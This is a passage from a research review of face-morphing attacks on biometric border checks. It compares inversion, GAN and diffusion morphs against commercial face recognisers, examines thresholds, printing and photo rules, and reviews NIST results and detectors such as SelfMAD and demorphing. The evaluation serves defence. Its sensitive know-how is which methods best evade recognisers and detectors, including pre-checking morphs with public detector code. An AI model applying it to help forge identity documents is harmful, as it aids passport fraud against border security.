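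Colbois and colleagues dropped the accomplice's photo from the input, so their networks had to draw the whole face from the midpoint embedding. They made morphs for two open recognisers, ArcFace and ElasticFace, and attacked each recogniser with both sets. This tests whether keeping a recogniser secret protects it more cleanly than the 2019 test did, because each recogniser serves as both the known and the unseen target. On the FRGC portraits, morphs from their more accurate network succeeded 88% to 90% of the time against the recogniser they were built for and 75% to 80% against the other, but the pictures were small, and blurry outside the face. A second network used a GAN to draw sharp, realistic faces, but these succeeded only 29% to 43% of the time on the known recogniser and 16% to 28% on the unseen one. At that point, attackers who wanted morphs realistic enough to fool a passport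 officer had to accept a lower success rate against the recogniser.

Otroshi Shahreza and his co-authors resolved most of that dilemma in the 2025 journal version of the work. Their program generates a face, compares its embedding with the midpoint and adjusts the input to bring the two closer. The realistic morphs now succeeded 94% to 99% of the time on the known recogniser and 77% to 84% on the unseen one. The tuning improved results on the unseen recogniser even though it used only the known one.

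This table compares the best inversion results with landmark morphs of the same pairs. The photos and pairs differ between studies, so the results are best compared within each row.

| Study | Inversion, known recogniser | Inversion, unseen recognisers | Landmark morphs, same unseen recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | 77% | 54% | 66% |
| Kelly and colleagues | 100% | 43% and 61% | 63% and 85% |
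| Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues | 99.5% to 99.8% | 83% and 94% | 97% and 95% |

The journal paper also suggests that infinitely many embeddings are optimal and that some might make stronger attacks than the midpoint. This looks like a mistake, because although infinitely many points are equally far from both people, the midpoint is the closest to both. Another target could help only against an unseen recogniser, which has a different midpoint.

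### Diffusion methods

Blasingame and Liu tested their guided search on data from SYN-MAD 2022, a morph detection competition that used portraits of 102 people. They morphed 500 pairs, and every morph matched both people on all three recognisers they tried. Landmark morphs of the same pairs matched both people in 88% to 98% of cases. An earlier diffusion method, which made 21 different blends and kept the best, did so in 93% to 96%.

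Blasingame and Liu support this with a proof that their search, which can alter the whole image at every step, can almost surely reach the best possible image, whereas the earlier method almost surely cannot. The theorem concerns only the score from the recogniser that guides the search, so it cannot explain success on other recognisers. It also does not guarantee that the search will find the best image in a limited number of steps.

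The 100% success rate, 500 out of 500, is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat more here because the pairs reuse the same 102 people. The recogniser that guided the search was not among the three tested, so this was a real test of transfer. But the guiding recogniser was another version of one of them, ArcFace, and developers train all three with closely related methods. The result therefore shows that a guided search carries over to recognisers of the same general kind, not that it would succeed 100% of the time against any recogniser at a border.

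Arc2Morph, which Di Domenico and colleagues published in February 2026, was tested on harder targets, three commercial recognisers that had ranked among the best in NIST's tests. The method extracts both identities with an open recogniser, blends them and uses a diffusion model to generate a face from the blend. On a set of photos of 200 real people, 98.7% of the morphs fooled all three products. The best of seven landmark methods reached 95.9%, and the other six between 70% and 89%. On MONOT, a set of portraits of 254 synthetic people, 63.6% of Arc2Morph's images fooled all three, compared with 74.0% for the best landmark method.

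A border gate normally runs one recogniser, so the average success against a single product is more informative than success against all three. In the paper's results, the shares of morphs that fooled at least one, at least two and all three products add up to the average number of products fooled per morph, and dividing that by three gives the average success rate. This is about 99% on the real faces and 83% on the synthetic ones for Arc2Morph, and 98% and 85% for the best landmark method. At least for these two sets, "comparable", the word in the paper's abstract, describes the results better than "noticeably higher", the phrase in its conclusion. The landmark collections contain both even and uneven blends. Uneven blends tend to be weaker, so the comparison would favour Arc2Morph if its morphs were all even.

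Two further tests on private collections favour Arc2Morph more clearly. One collection includes 612 live photos taken by real automated gates, some at the airports of Lisbon and Athens. On that collection, Arc2Morph beat every landmark and deep-learning method in a comparison using six recognisers. This is probably the most realistic evidence in the paper. A result on MONOT, where 84% of morphs matched ten different "live" photos of both people on all three products, deserves much less weight. The model that made the morphs also generated those photos, and Di Domenico and colleagues acknowledge that this gave their morphs an advantage.

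Arc2Morph also worked slightly better when the team blended the identities in a richer representation derived from the embeddings than in the embeddings themselves. Di Domenico and colleagues think the richer representation captures finer detail. The result also fits the geometry, because the exact midpoint between two identities on an open recogniser's sphere need not be the midpoint on the spheres of the three commercial products.

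### How much of the gap is left

Generated morphs fall very little short of the ideal against a known recogniser. The success rate has risen from 77% to over 99%, and although the later studies used more favourable pairs, the angles that Kelly and colleagues measured support the same conclusion. The remaining shortfall is hard to see in an MMPMR, which counts a morph that barely passes the same as one exactly at the midpoint. It would matter only at a stricter threshold, or when ageing has made the live faces differ more from the reference photos.

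Nobody outside the company can measure how far morphs are from the ideal on an unseen commercial recogniser. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues attacked a closed product that returned only comparison scores. Without embeddings, they could not compute its midpoint or tell how far their morphs were from it. The only known limit is that an ideal morph cannot succeed more than 100% of the time. After printing and scanning, 91% of their diffusion-based inversion morphs matched both people on this product, so ideal morphs could have raised the success rate by at most nine percentage points. On Arc2Morph's synthetic faces, the possible increase would be about 17 points.

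Landmark morphs are a more practical benchmark, and they still had the highest success rate on the closed product, at 94%. The version that reached 94% blends the entire picture and leaves ghostly edges. A version that blends only the face looks cleaner but succeeded only 77% of the time. The diffusion-based morphs have no such ghosting, so morphs since 2019 may have improved less in how often they succeed than in succeeding without such flaws.

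### Pairs, photos and thresholds

High success rates depend partly on pairing people who look alike. Andrews and colleagues paired people at random, but when they counted only the more similar half of the pairs, the landmark success rate on the third recogniser rose from 66% to 77%. Nearly all the later studies choose similar people from the start. SYN-MAD uses the 250 most similar pairs of each sex, as measured by ElasticFace, one of the recognisers Blasingame and Liu later attacked. *R-FLoRA* (2026), a detection study, pairs people of the same gender and ethnicity and uses a recogniser to choose among them.

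Such a selection is realistic and not very extreme. If men and women are about equally numerous among SYN-MAD's 102 people, the 500 pairs are roughly the closest fifth of all same-sex pairs. An impostor who can choose from a few dozen possible accomplices could do about as well, but one with only a single possible accomplice might not.

The choice of photos matters at least as much as the choice between good methods. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues ran the same methods on FRGC and on the London portraits also used in SYN-MAD. The cleaner landmark morphs succeeded against ArcFace 85% of the time on FRGC and 94% on the London portraits, and realistic inversion morphs built on the other recogniser went from 84% to 95%. The London set has only a neutral and a smiling frontal portrait of each person, in even lighting, so comparing the two is much easier than comparing a tired traveller with a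 photo from eight years ago.

The success rate also depends on how many attempts the two people get. When a data set has several live photos of each person, the usual figure counts a morph as successful if at least one photo of each matches. A stricter measure, also common, is how often both people would get through with one randomly chosen photo each. By that measure, the best inversion morphs on FRGC drop from 94% to 86% and from 83% to 71% on the unseen recognisers, but only from about 99.8% to 98% on ArcFace when it is the known one. The closed product's rate drops from 91% to 83%. The rate at a gate that allows a second try would be between the two measures.

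*Printed and Scanned* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) set its thresholds for a 0.1% false match rate on web photos and applied them to studio portraits. That rate is not lenient by Frontex's standards, but the thresholds may be, so the paper's success rates may be somewhat inflated for the same reason as the 95% for ideal attacks.

Stricter settings reduce success by very different amounts. In the same study, lowering the false match rate from 1% to 0.1% cut the success of one set of landmark morphs on ArcFace from 99% to 96%, and that of one set of GAN morphs from 93% to 71%. In 2019, lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% roughly halved the success of inversion. Marriott and colleagues' 2% to 3% success rate for GAN morphs, at one false match in 100,000, fits this pattern. The near-perfect scores depend on fairly similar pairs, good photos and the threshold that border agencies use, and a competent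 attack would largely meet these conditions.

### Printing, scanning and photo rules

In countries where applicants hand in a printed photo, a morph must still work after being printed and scanned. Paulo and colleagues printed and rescanned 5,483 morphs made with six methods, including landmark, GAN and diffusion morphs, and tested them on four open recognisers. Before printing, between 71% and 99% of morphs succeeded, depending on the method and the recogniser. After printing and scanning, the range was 81% to over 99%. The success rate of the weakest combination, a set of GAN morphs attacking ArcFace, rose from 71% to 83% or 89%, depending on scan resolution.

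Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing makes the attack better because it smooths away small unnatural details and leaves the coarser structure that recognisers use to identify a face. Another possible explanation is that printing makes recognisers score all faces as slightly more similar. Strangers would then also match more often, because the study kept the thresholds set on digital photos. Comparing printed photos of different people would settle this. The prints were about twice as wide and tall as an ordinary passport photo, and a smaller print would have lost more detail.

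Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues used smaller prints and got mixed results. On ArcFace, printing reduced the success rate of the ghostly landmark morphs from 95% to 88% and that of the best inversion morphs built on the other recogniser from 94% to 92%. On ElasticFace, the success rate of the corresponding inversion morphs rose from 83% to 95%. The experiment also tested whether inversion works by hiding a faint pattern in the picture that only a recogniser would pick up. Printing ought to damage such a pattern. Since the morphs still worked after printing, and also worked on a product unrelated to the recognisers used to make them, they probably carry a real likeness of both people. The same test would be more interesting on the images made by Kelly and colleagues, which transferred poorly.

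For inversion, photo rules have been a bigger obstacle than printing. A network that generates a face from an embedding has to invent the expression, background and hair. The realistic inversion morphs often smile, have a patterned background or show a rounder face than either contributor. Many countries would reject such a photo even if nobody suspected a morph. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues regard the background as a small problem and the expression as one that needs more work.

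Newer generators are designed with the rules for document photos in mind. Arc2Morph controls pose, expression and background, but not yet lighting, gaze or exposure. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *StableMorph*, generate the full head and shoulders, as document photos require, where many earlier methods produced only a tight crop of the face. They also scored their images with the reference software for the international standard on face image quality. On the London portraits, the morphs averaged 96.5 for sharpness, against 95.7 for the genuine photos and 20 to 40 for two landmark-based methods. Online application systems increasingly check image quality automatically, and could reject a blurry morph without detecting that it is a morph. The StableMorph images were slightly less successful at fooling face recognition than other methods' morphs on the London portraits, but on FRGC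 their success fell less as the number of recognisers to be fooled increased.

No one in this field has yet tested printed morphs that meet the photo rules against commercial products. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues printed their morphs and tested them on a closed commercial product, but many of the pictures would have broken the rules. Di Domenico and colleagues came closer to meeting the rules and also tested commercial products, but they used digital files. Printing barely weakened any of the older methods, so it would be surprising if it stopped the newer ones, and attackers would not need to print anything in a country that accepts uploads.

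## Whether better recognisers resist morphs

Face recognition has become far more accurate since the first morphing experiments, but this has done little to stop morphs. *NIST Symposium*, a set of slides on the state of biometrics by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reports that Rank One Computing (now ROC) cut its recogniser's false non-match rate from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023, at a false match rate of one in a million. Grother, Ngan and Watson also warn that every modern recogniser NIST had tested was vulnerable to morphs, as were the recognisers already in use that parts of the US government had tested.

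### NIST's comparison

NIST plots recognisers on a chart with the false non-match rate along the bottom and the MMPMR up the side. It sets each recogniser's threshold to a false match rate of one in 10,000, ten times stricter than Frontex asks for. A good recogniser would be in the bottom left corner, where it rejects few honest people and few morphs match both contributors. The chart covers general recognisers and a smaller group built to resist morphs.

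Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, picked out four examples from the chart as it stood in November 2022.

| Recogniser | Built to resist morphs | Same-person pairs rejected | Morphs matched to both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercore | No | under 1% | 24% |
| Tinkoff | No | 2.4% | 11% |
| Another general recogniser | No | 1.2% | 39% |
| University of Coimbra | Yes | 11.2% | 4.8% |

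The Coimbra recogniser let through the fewest morphs, but it also rejected one honest person in nine. If 10,000 honest travellers and ten people with morphs arrived at a gate, it would turn away about 880 more honest travellers than the Tinkoff recogniser and stop less than one additional morph. Border agencies would not accept that. Special training may not be the reason it let through so few morphs, because any recogniser matches fewer morphs if its operator is willing to reject more honest people.

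Ngan's 2022 results also suggested that more accurate recognisers tend to be particularly vulnerable to morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving*. Her talk in May 2026 followed five leading developers (Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC) over seven years. Biometric Update reported that their ordinary miss rates had fallen markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

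### Convenience or security

NIST's method partly explains this result. NIST fixed the false match rate, which leads to the "morphing attack paradox" described earlier, in which a better recogniser also accepts morphs more easily. Marriott and colleagues, most of whom worked for the recogniser developer Idemia, compared a 2017 recogniser with a 2019 one, first at the same false match rate and then at the same false non-match rate.

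| | 2017 recogniser | 2019 recogniser, same false match rate | 2019 recogniser, same false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches per million | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Same-person pairs rejected | 0.73% | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| Success of morphs from averaged GAN codes | 1.99% | 2.96% | 0.07% |
| Success of morphs tuned with a recogniser | 3.88% | 2.34% | 0.00% |

Switching to the 2019 recogniser at the same false match rate would have cut rejections of honest people by two thirds, but the averaged morphs would have worked more often. Keeping the old false non-match rate instead would have stopped nearly all morphs of both kinds. Marriott and colleagues therefore recommend testing on morphs before choosing a threshold.

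That seems sensible, but the morphs in this experiment were weak, and fewer than 4% worked even on the older recogniser. A stricter false match rate may do much less against later morphs, which come closer to the ideal. On the evenly spread 128-dimensional sphere used earlier, going from one false match in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the threshold only from about 74 degrees to 66. That would still admit the ideal morph of two strangers whose faces have each drifted by 50 degrees, since that morph is about 63 degrees from each of them. Real faces are less evenly spread, which would make the actual threshold somewhat stricter. Judging by ROC's figures, operators with good photos still seem to have plenty of room to tighten their thresholds. NIST's chart uses a single false match rate, so it does not show how many morphs this would stop.

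One threshold also doesn't protect everybody equally. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports how often an Innovatrics recogniser falsely matched pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same part of the world. At the same threshold, the rate ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on the region. In regions with a higher rate, more pairs of embeddings lie close together, so an impostor would probably find a suitable accomplice more easily.

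### Morphing attack potential

Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna presented more hopeful research at the same workshop as Ngan. Her early-stage work indicates that recognisers are getting better at resisting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. The article gives no figures and adds that the attacks are evolving too.

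Franco used a measure called morphing attack potential, which the international standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 describes. Testers compare each morph with several live photos of both contributors, on several recognisers. They then report a table instead of a single percentage. Here is an invented example with three live photos of each person and three recognisers:

| Photos of each person that match | On at least one recogniser | On at least two | On all three |
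|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| At least two | 80% | 62% | 45% |
| All three | 65% | 45% | 30% |

The 90% at the top left is the success rate for attackers who get three tries and can choose the border with the weakest recogniser. The 30% at the bottom right is the share of morphs that work every time on every recogniser. With older measures, testers had to choose how strictly to count.

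The table gives a fuller picture, but it can make an improvement in one recogniser look like a general one. If one of the three developers released a recogniser that rejected every morph, the whole right-hand column would drop to zero. The top left figure would stay at 75% or more, because any morph that fooled two of the original recognisers would still fool at least one of the two that remain. Most attackers would be little affected unless they had to cross a border that used the new recogniser.

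### Why the two findings may differ

Ngan and Franco could both be right. A newer recogniser might still match most morphs to both people, but with fewer of their live photos. The lower rows of Franco's table would then improve, while the top row, which is closer to a simple MMPMR, would stay much the same.

The choice of morphs could also explain the difference. Ngan and Grother note that recognisers differ in how sensitive they are to morphs made in different ways. In the experiment by Marriott and colleagues, the newer recogniser was worse than the older one on averaged morphs but better on tuned ones, at the same false match rate. A tester using only one of these types would have reported that recognisers were becoming more vulnerable or less vulnerable, depending on the type.

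Thresholds are less likely to explain the difference if Franco also fixed the false match rate, as she and Ferrara did in their earlier tests at the Frontex setting. If she instead let the threshold become stricter as recognisers improved, it could explain much of the difference.

For now, NIST's finding deserves more weight because it covers seven years and five major developers, and NIST tests on photos that developers have never seen. It also applies directly to a border agency that plans to install a newer recogniser and keep its present false match rate, and it suggests that the upgrade alone won't stop morphs.

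### Training for tighter clusters

To reject ideal morphs, a recogniser has to place each person's photos closer together, and developers already train for something like this. In the common ArcFace method, the network learns a central direction on the sphere for each person in the training set. Training penalises the network unless each photo is closer, by a set margin, to the correct person's central direction than to anyone else's.

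The usual margin is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If two people's centres are 90 degrees apart, a photo on the arc between them, at an angle θ from its own centre, satisfies the margin only if θ + 29 is less than 90 − θ, so θ must be below about 31 degrees. Successful training therefore leaves none of the training set's genuine photos in the middle of the arc, including at 45 degrees, where the ideal morph would be. But training doesn't determine where the network will put a morph, and in practice that is usually near the middle.

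Andrews and colleagues also foresaw a problem with overfitting. A network can learn to cluster each training subject's photos very tightly, partly by memorising them, without doing the same for new faces. Forcing tighter clusters may therefore make the network worse at recognising people it hasn't seen, which includes almost every passport holder.

Faces also change with age. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview AI recogniser missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had joined a database of 1.6 million in their early teens and came back ten years later. A database search is harder than a check at a gate, and young teenagers are an extreme case, but the result shows why a recogniser cannot simply require two photos of one person to be nearly identical.

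### MorphGuard

Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025), in *MorphGuard*, tried adding morphs to the training data. Both work at the University of Coimbra, whose earlier recogniser appears in NIST's comparison. They first had to decide how to label a morph, since ordinary training requires each image to belong to exactly one person.

Their solution is to give the network two classification layers. They divide the training subjects into two groups and only make morphs of people from different groups. For a morph of A and B, the first layer has to answer A and the second has to answer B. For a genuine photo of A, both have to answer A. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

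loss = −log P₁(first label) − log P₂(second label),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two layers assign to the required labels. Each layer computes its probability as in ArcFace:

P(y) = exp[s cos(θ_y + m)] / (exp[s cos(θ_y + m)] + Σ exp[s cos θ_j]).

Here θ_y is the angle from the image to the centre of the required person, the sum runs over everyone else in the training set, s is a scaling constant and m is the margin. Genuine photos always use a margin of 0.5. For morphs, Medvedev and Gonçalves tried margins between 0.2 and 0.6 and preferred 0.4, which pulls morphs towards their contributors a little less strongly than genuine photos are pulled towards the person they show.

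It isn't obvious why this should keep morphs away from their contributors. Both layers reward the network for placing a morph near one of the two people, and neither ever has to classify it as nobody. The smaller margin only weakens the reward.

For training data, Medvedev and Gonçalves kept about 500,000 VGGFace2 photos that were good enough for morphing and added about 250,000 morphs from each of three methods: landmark, GAN and diffusion. Some of the morphs were "selfmorphs", blends of two photos of the same person, which they labelled as genuine so that the network could not rely on traces of blending.

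They tested six kinds of morph. The table gives the success rates for three of them, at thresholds that reject 1% of same-person pairs.

| Training | Landmark | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine photos only | 88.6% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| With morphs, equal margins | 88.6% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| With morphs, preferred margin (0.4) | 87.7% | 81.9% | 83.0% |
| With morphs, larger margin (0.55) | 85.9% | 78.4% | 80.3% |

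The preferred margin, 0.4, reduced the morphs' success rate by about one to three percentage points. The larger margin reduced it more, but Medvedev and Gonçalves chose 0.4 because it gave the best overall balance between morphs accepted and honest pairs rejected. With either margin, roughly four out of five morphs still worked.

The effect on ordinary accuracy is harder to judge, because the network with equal margins may have turned out badly by chance. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it rejected 31.5% of same-person pairs in the main test, while the networks with margins just above and just below the equal setting rejected 17.7% and 13.8%. The network with the preferred margin rejected 15.7%. Several training runs at each setting would show how much of the difference between the preferred and equal margins was chance.

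Retraining an existing recogniser worked less well. Morph success rates fell for three of the six kinds and rose slightly for the other three. Medvedev and Gonçalves describe a "noticeable improvement" in ordinary accuracy on good-quality photos, but by their own figures it worsened, with rejections of same-person pairs rising from 27.7% to 30.5%.

All these networks were also much weaker than commercial products. To reject only 1% of honest pairs, they needed very lenient thresholds, which would accept many strangers as well as morphs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the same training would affect a leading recogniser. It also leaves the overfitting question open, because the training never made the clusters tight enough to stop morphs.

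### Would solving twins solve morphing?

NIST hopes that if developers work on "the twins problem", "the morphing problem may naturally go away", as Biometric Update quotes Ngan. Developers have good reasons besides morphing to work on it. Twins and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022, according to Grother, and recognisers can also confuse siblings. NIST slides from 2025 show recognisers from Idemia and Paravision falsely matching a pair of twins, as well as Ngan and her sister, with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach.

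A recogniser that used moles and other small details to separate twins might also reject morphs, because a morph tends to blur or mix these details. Whether it would depends on how developers separate the twins. A threshold below the angle between two people is enough to tell them apart, but stopping every morph of them requires a threshold below half that angle.

Four invented recognisers illustrate the difference. In each, strangers' faces are 90 degrees apart and, for simplicity, the live faces have not drifted from the reference photos.

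| Recogniser | Threshold | Angle between twins | Separates twins | Stops ideal morphs of strangers | Stops ideal morphs of twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses twins | 65° | 30° | No | No | No |
| Pushes twins apart | 65° | 80° | Yes | No | No |
| Clusters each person tightly | 40° | 50° | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does both | 40° | 85° | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer who only pushes twins apart solves the twins problem but doesn't make morphing attacks any harder. Tighter clusters allow a lower threshold, which stops ideal morphs of strangers. Morphs of twins, or of any other two people who look alike, still get through unless the pair is also more than 80 degrees apart. NIST's hope is therefore reasonable for most pairs if work on twins leads to tighter clusters, but protecting every pair would take much more.

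The photos may not be good enough either. Grother thinks people may still be better than recognisers at telling twins and siblings apart if the image quality is adequate, but passport chips often hold small images. Grother gives 0.3 megapixels for electronic passports issued between 2004 and 2016, and Grother and colleagues put a chip's face image at about 15 kilobytes. A faint mole could easily disappear at that size, and a recogniser that depended on such marks would then struggle with both twins and morphs.

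NIST runs separate benchmarks for twins and morphs, so it could compare how recognisers do on both. If better recognisers do resist morphs, those that confuse the fewest twins should also match the fewest morphs, even after allowing for how many honest people they reject.

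## How well automatic detectors perform on unfamiliar morphs

Face recognition systems still accept most good morphs, so much of the defence depends on software that detects them. Andrews and colleagues guessed that a detector built on the morphs of 2019 would fail by 2021. They were thinking of supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled examples of genuine photos and morphs. This works when later images resemble the examples. Ordinary photographs of objects and places change little from year to year, but attackers have good reason to change their morphs. Andrews and colleagues also doubted that regulated companies could keep pace with attackers who follow no rules.

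They had more hope for anomaly detection, in which a network is trained only on genuine photos, learns how much they normally vary, and flags anything outside that range. They argued that such a detector would not inevitably become obsolete, and expected it to match supervised detectors on known traces and also catch improved morphs.

### What the detectors look for

The traces that single-image detectors look for vary with the morphing method. Blending can leave ghostly edges around the irises, nostrils and lips, or abrupt changes in skin texture. An image blended from two photos may also contain traces invisible to the eye, such as the noise patterns of two cameras, signs of double compression, or physically impossible lighting on the skin. Morphs made by generative models often lack these flaws, but GANs tend to leave a faint, regular pattern in the image's frequency spectrum, and diffusion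 models can leave too much or too little of certain frequencies.

Early detectors measured one such trace at a time with hand-written rules. Most newer detectors are neural networks that learn the traces from examples, and some combine the two approaches. *R-FLoRA*, from April 2026, uses statistics of an image's finest detail to adjust a large, pre-trained vision network. It was more accurate than nine other detectors on four collections of passport-style photos that included morphs made with seven methods.

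*Deep Face Representations for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2020) divides differential detectors into two groups. Some compare features of the document photo and the trusted photo, such as embeddings or the positions of facial landmarks, and learn which differences suggest a second person. Others try to undo the morph (demorphing) by removing the trusted face from the document photo and examining what remains. The same person remains if the document photo is genuine, but the hidden second face should become more prominent if it is a morph.

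Jin and colleagues recently proposed a different cue. Their program morphs the document photo with the trusted photo and measures how much its similarity to the trusted photo changes. If morphing always produced an embedding exactly halfway between two faces, this change would depend only on the original angle and would add no information. Any benefit must therefore come from real morphs departing from the halfway point. In tests on two public collections, Jin and colleagues found that this cue complements others.

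### NIST's tests on hidden photos

NIST has tested detectors since 2018 on photos that developers have never seen. The morphs range from crude ones with obvious flaws to carefully made ones with almost no visible traces, and NIST keeps some of the morphing methods secret.

Early results were poor. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reported that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1%, except for a University of Bologna detector that missed only 5% of one set. NIST had made that set from hidden photos, with software that used the Bologna laboratory's own published technique. The detector could not have memorised the images, but it had evidently learned the traces of that technique.

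Differential detectors were not ready either. All of them had very high miss rates when false detections were limited to 1%. At the much looser limit of 10%, one detector from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, stood out, missing at most 16% of morphs on each of six data sets.

| Date | Detectors | False detection rate | Share of morphs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Single-image, generally | 1% | Under 12% |
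| July 2020 | Bologna's, on its own laboratory's technique | 1% | 95% |
| July 2020 | Best differential | 10% | 84% or more |
| August 2025 | Best single-image, familiar generator | 1% | Up to 100% |
| August 2025 | Best single-image, unfamiliar generator | 1% | Can fall well below 40% |
| August 2025 | Best differential, various generators | Not stated | 72% to 90% |
| May 2026 | A leading differential detector | 1% | About 72% |

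The 2025 figures come from NIST's announcement of its guide to morph detection, and the 2026 figure comes from Biometric Update's report on Ngan's workshop talk. The 2025 differential results probably also refer to a 1% false detection rate, since 72% is also the bottom of the 2025 range.

Andrews and colleagues were largely right about supervised single-image detectors. After five years of work, the best of them are nearly perfect on morphs from familiar generators but can still miss most morphs from unfamiliar ones. Performance on unfamiliar generators matters more against a careful attacker, because the attacker chooses the generator. The source code of SelfMAD, a detector described below, is public, and an attacker could also use a program like it to check a morph before submitting it.

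Differential detectors have held up much better, which Ngan and Grother attribute to the detectors' origins in face recognition. These detectors mostly compare identities, and a morph must contain a second identity however it was made, whereas a new generator may leave none of the traces that older ones left. NIST keeps making the test harder, so the apparent standstill between 2025 and 2026 may hide some progress. Ngan said NIST had recently added morphs from two diffusion methods, though Biometric Update's account of her talk gives no separate results for them. Biometric Update also reports that Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, speaking at the same workshop, called diffusion morphs the hardest to detect and recommended training on them.

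NIST last updated its public leaderboard on 9 January 2026, when it added a detector from the German security company secunet. A detector that catches 72% of morphs at a false detection rate of 1% will normally catch fewer at the leaderboard's stricter 0.3%, and cannot catch more.

### Simulating the traces

One response to unfamiliar morphs is to stop training on particular generators. Ivanovska, Todorov and colleagues (2025), in *SelfMAD*, trained a detector on 25,000 genuine photos and no morphs at all. (The "genuine" photos showed computer-generated people, which avoids privacy problems, but nobody had morphed them.) Their program damages each photo in ways that resemble morphing:

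- It makes a copy, shifts, stretches and rescales it slightly, and blends it with the original. This imitates the misaligned edges of a landmark morph. Sometimes it blends only certain parts of the face, such as the eyes and mouth.
- It then adds a random pattern of grids, stripes or checkerboards to the photo's frequencies, to imitate the traces of GANs and diffusion models.

A neural network learns to distinguish the damaged photos from the undamaged ones. Both versions show the same person, so the network cannot rely on identity.

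Ivanovska and colleagues tested the result on 14 sets of morphs and compared it with other detectors by equal error rate. This is the error rate at the setting where the share of morphs a detector misses equals the share of genuine photos it falsely flags. Random guessing would score 50%. The first three rows below all use the London portraits. The supervised column shows PW-MAD trained on a set of synthetic faces and morphs, the combination with the best average among the 15 pairings of supervised detector and training set compared. SPL-MAD is an anomaly detector.

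| Morphs | SelfMAD | SPL-MAD | Best supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark, four methods | 0% to 3.5% | 1.0% to 6.4% | 2.0% to 9.9% |
| GAN | 10.3% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Diffusion, from Blasingame and Liu's guided search | 7.6% | 37.7% | 42.2% |
| Average over all 14 sets | 5.6% | 15.8% | 16.7% |

The results in the supervised column are close to what Andrews and colleagues predicted. A detector that did well on most landmark morphs performed close to chance on diffusion morphs of the same people.

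The age of a method is only part of the explanation. When PW-MAD was trained on landmark morphs of real people instead, its error was only 17% on the diffusion morphs but 36% on two of the four landmark sets. The choice of training photos apparently mattered as much as the choice of generator. A passport office therefore cannot assume that a detector trained on landmark morphs will recognise landmark morphs of its own applicants.

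SelfMAD is a large improvement, but it is less ready for use than its equal error rates suggest. To miss no more than 5% of morphs, it would have to flag 38% of genuine photos in the guided-search set and 13% on average across all the sets. Passport offices need far lower false detection rates, and Ivanovska and colleagues do not report how many morphs SelfMAD would catch at rates of 1% or 0.3%. They also chose the best of four network designs by its results on the test sets, which probably makes the reported error rates slightly too low.

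A second experiment shows how much SelfMAD depends on simulating the right traces. Removing the frequency patterns raised its error on the guided-search morphs from 7.6% to 26%, but lowered its error on another diffusion method from 5.9% to 2.2%. With only those patterns, its average error was 66%, worse than guessing. SelfMAD works without examples from a new generator, but its developers must roughly anticipate the traces that generator will leave.

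### Learning only from genuine photos

Anomaly detection has no such requirement, which is why Andrews and colleagues favoured it. *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection* (2022) reports that the first attempt at single-image anomaly detection had error rates of roughly 50% on unknown attacks. The paper introduced SPL-MAD, which trains a network to compress face photos and rebuild them. The network rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unusual ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests a morph. During training, SPL-MAD gradually ignores suspicious images, so its developers could use large public face collections without checking every picture. These collections were hundreds of times larger than existing sets of morphs.

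SPL-MAD had an average error of 15.8%, lower than any of the 15 supervised combinations in the SelfMAD comparison, which averaged about 30%. This gives some support to the 2019 hypothesis. But SPL-MAD beat the best supervised combination by only one percentage point, and its 38% error on guided-search morphs shows that an anomaly detector can become obsolete too. Learning the normal range of photos doesn't help if a new generator produces images within that range. In the extreme case, the total variation distance limit described earlier applies to every single-image detector, however it was trained.

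Some anomaly detectors have done much worse. MAD-DDPM, which uses a diffusion model to learn what genuine photos look like, averaged 24% in the same comparison. When its threshold was set to miss only 5% of morphs, it flagged about 95% of genuine photos on every test set, which is no better than flagging 95% of all photos at random.

*SRL-MAD* (2026) describes a detector that learns the fine frequency detail of genuine photos. It was competitive with SPL-MAD and MAD-DDPM, and in several comparisons it beat supervised detectors. SelfMAD++, a successor to SelfMAD, also achieved low error rates, which *SRL-MAD* attributes to training on simulated traces. So far, detectors trained on simulated morphing traces have worked better than those trained only on genuine photos, although both kinds can fail on a generator that leaves unexpected traces or hardly any.

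### Recovering the hidden face

Demorphing avoids most of this guesswork by looking for the second person in a morph. *SFDemorpher* (Ismayilov and Spreeuwers, 2026) describes a program that generates a new face from a document photo and a trusted photo. The new face should show the same person if the document photo is genuine, or the contributor missing from the trusted photo if it is a morph. An ordinary face recogniser then compares the new face with the trusted photo, and low similarity indicates a morph.

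Most earlier demorphing programs were trained only on morphs, so they removed part of the identity even from genuine photos. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers alternated morphs with genuine documents when training theirs. They penalised the program for producing a face that resembled the person in the trusted photo when the document was a morph, and rewarded it for leaving the face unchanged when the document was genuine. Paired document and live photos are scarce, so 80% of the training data showed synthetic people.

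The program was tested on photos of real people using 13 morphing methods, only one of which had appeared in training. The results for 200 people from the FEI collection are the most informative because they cover checks at both the border and the issuing office. The table also gives results for AdaFace, a plain recogniser, without demorphing.

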